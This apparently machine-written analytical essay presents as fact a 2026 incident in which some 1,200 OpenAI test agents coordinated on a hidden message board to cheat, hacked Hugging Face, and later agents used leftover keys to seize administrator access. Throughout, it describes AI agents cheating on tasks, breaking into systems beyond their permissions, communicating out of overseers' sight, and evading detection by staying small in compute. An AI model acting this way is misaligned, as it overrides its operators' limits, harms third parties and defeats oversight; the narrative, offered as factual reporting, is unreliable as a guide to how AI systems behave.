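The group of agents at OpenAI used a negligible part of the company's fleet, even at the highest estimate of computing per agent. Anthropic's 30,000 agents also used a negligible share of that company's computing budget at the basic estimate, but if each agent used a hundred times as much computing, they would be one of the company's largest uses of chips.

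OpenAI's investigation of the incident almost certainly used more computing than the incident itself. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by early August the company had used 3 million GPU-hours to search its records, including more than 7 billion log entries. That is an average of about 7,800 GPUs running for the 16 days since OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack. At the basic estimate, the 1,200 agents used about 16,000 H100e-hours in five days, less than 1 per cent of the investigation's total. Even if each agent used a hundred times more, the group's total would be about half the investigation's.

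### All copies of one model

The 1,200 agents are one possible definition of the system. They ran on two models, and other copies of both models took no part. An estimate of one system's share of the world's chips could instead count every copy of a model, wherever it runs.

This way of counting assumes that copies with the same parameters tend to behave alike, even if they never communicate. It is the right way to estimate how far a fault in a model would spread. For example, if a model has learned to cheat when a task is impossible, every copy may do so, whichever customer it works for.

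The incident gives this assumption some support. The main model, which OpenAI used only for research, ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. Agents often understood one another's very short messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them joined the attack. But these agents were not a random sample of copies. Many had come to the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

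Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the board. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5 per cent or so of the attacking agents, was also available to the public at the time, so a count of all its copies would include a huge number that were answering ordinary questions. The copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards, unlike those that served customers. Copies of a model have the same parameters, but their instructions, tools and safeguards can differ enough to change what they do.

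### Copies on other companies' clouds

Some copies run on chips that the developer doesn't control. Amazon has joined Microsoft in selling OpenAI's models on its cloud, and customers can get Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic.

In May 2026 Epoch AI suggested that the copies at Microsoft would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's computing capacity, and at most 50 per cent. By September it treated 25 per cent as a high estimate. A quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is about 440,000 H100e. Adding the 870,000 H100e that OpenAI used to serve its own users gives 1.3 million, or 8 per cent of the world's operating fleet. Several models shared this capacity, so 8 per cent is an upper limit for any one of them. At Epoch's earlier maximum of 50 per cent, the limit would be 11 per cent.

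Epoch AI estimates that copies of Claude sold through cloud companies used roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025, or about 120,000 H100e at the end of that year. Anthropic's total already includes this capacity, because the company pays for the chips.

Who pays for a copy doesn't determine who can stop it. If OpenAI found a dangerous fault in a model, it could shut down the copies on its own chips but would probably need Microsoft's and Amazon's help to stop the others. Nobody could be sure of stopping every copy of an open-weight model, since anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. A model can therefore run on more of the world's chips than any one company can switch off.

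### Everything one developer runs

A second possibility is to count all the chips a developer uses, whatever they are doing. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this comes to 11 per cent of the world's operating fleet, including chips used for training runs, experiments and several models. The count assumes only that one management controls all the chips, so the runs and models need not share an aim or exchange messages.

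This figure is the best basis for estimating how much capacity a company could redirect to a new purpose, or how much a person or an AI system would control after taking over the company's whole computing infrastructure. The 1,200 agents came nowhere near such a takeover.

A developer can control the chips without knowing what its models are doing with them. OpenAI's staff learned on 27 June that agents in an earlier run of the same test were leaving messages for one another, and decided the run could continue. The group in the July test formed on 8 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, after the attack was over. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and stopped the test.

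Turning off the main model took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. OpenAI calls it a "low-traffic checkpoint" (a copy of a model saved during training). Apparently, a company with more than a million chips can lose track of a version that uses very few of them.

OpenAI could have stopped every one of these agents at any time, so their chips count throughout as capacity it could redirect. However, they do not count as capacity under its effective supervision, at least until 20 July.

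### One coordinated group

The smallest of the three counts includes only copies that exchange information and act toward a shared goal. The copies can be of different models and belong to different developers, and no person needs to have authorised the group. This is the count to use for estimating how much computing is going into a particular plan, such as an attack.

By this measure the group in July had between 130 and 13,000 H100e. The table compares it with the two larger counts for OpenAI.

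| What to count | Capacity (H100e) | Share of the world's 16 million | What it assumes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies serving users, including Microsoft's | up to 1.3 million | up to 8% | Copies behave alike | How far could a fault spread? |
| Everything OpenAI runs | 1.74 million | 11% | One company controls the chips | How much could the company redirect? |
| The group in July 2026 | 130–13,000 | under 0.1% | Agents communicate and have a common aim | How much went into one plan? |

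The agents met the condition about communication more clearly than the one about a common aim. Each had its own task, and some that had met on the message board came into conflict over shared tools. But many cooperated on projects that would help all of them cheat, and some risked ruining their own scores to get information for the rest. This is strong evidence of a common aim, although the agents adopted that aim after they found one another.

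No single agent controlled the group of 1,200, which was closer to a loose organisation with several managers than to a single mind. One of the main coordinators gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received work traceable to it. It had taken over from an agent with a smaller remaining budget, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) also reported. Other coordinators became more important during the attack.

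It is also hard to decide whether agents that run at different times belong to the same group. On 19 July, agents in a separate test used access keys left behind by the earlier agents to gain administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's servers. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that these agents had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran on a different model and may never have exchanged a message with the original group, most of which had stopped a week earlier. Counting only agents that run at the same time would miss this connection, but counting everyone who uses an earlier agent's results could eventually include most of a laboratory.

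Estimates of computing capacity make more sense if they count only the agents active at a given moment, since chips that ran an agent last week are now doing something else. Estimates of what a group can achieve should also include what earlier agents left behind.

Anthropic's 30,000 agents would count as one coordinated group only if they had a common aim and could communicate. As far as is known, they were doing separate jobs for the company's staff. Their number shows how many copies a developer may already be running on one platform. If a group like the one in July drew in all 30,000, it would have 25 times as many members without anyone assigning it more chips.

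### Whether a small share means a small effect

In early 2026, METR judged that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments. The July incident is clear evidence that such deployments can do harm even if they stay small. The agents used probably less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's chips, yet they broke into another company, and OpenAI needed weeks and millions of GPU-hours to find out what they had done.

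A small share of the world's AI chips can be enough for hacking, because an attacker needs to find only one way in, and once one agent had found it, hundreds could use it. A group with a small share may also have more skilled labour than its target. At 50 tokens a second, 1,200 agents write 5.2 billion tokens a day. If a person's working day is equivalent to an estimated 2.7 million tokens, the agents could do as much work as 1,900 people on tasks within their abilities. Few companies could assign that many security specialists to a single problem.

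A small group is also hard to notice from its use of chips, because nobody at OpenAI would notice the loss of 130 H100e out of 1.74 million, or even 1,300. The first visible strain was on one of the company's shared internal services, which failed under heavy use by agents on 4 July, before the July group had formed. OpenAI found the July group's attack through a security alert, not a shortage of computing capacity.

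The group didn't have to compete for its chips, either. The agents received them automatically as part of a test that managers had approved, whereas a rival project inside OpenAI would have had to ask management for GPUs. The group grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July for its own reasons, and some of them joined.

But depending on OpenAI also made the group fragile. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI model had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, but think an outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Renting 130 H100s outside OpenAI would have cost about $8,500 a day in October 2026, but the main model was not available there.

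The small figure for computing also excludes training, for which OpenAI had used far more chips than the agents needed to run. An organisation with only 130 H100s could not have trained these models, although it might be able to run a stolen copy or an open-weight model of similar ability.

A small share of computing capacity would still seriously limit other kinds of work. A group that wanted to train a better model would need chips for experiments as well as for its own agents, and 1,300 H100e are less than 0.1 per cent of what OpenAI had for all its work. A group that wanted to replace a large part of the world's office workers would need millions of copies. In both cases, the group would have to take chips from people who would notice they were missing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to do this because the chips they already had were enough.
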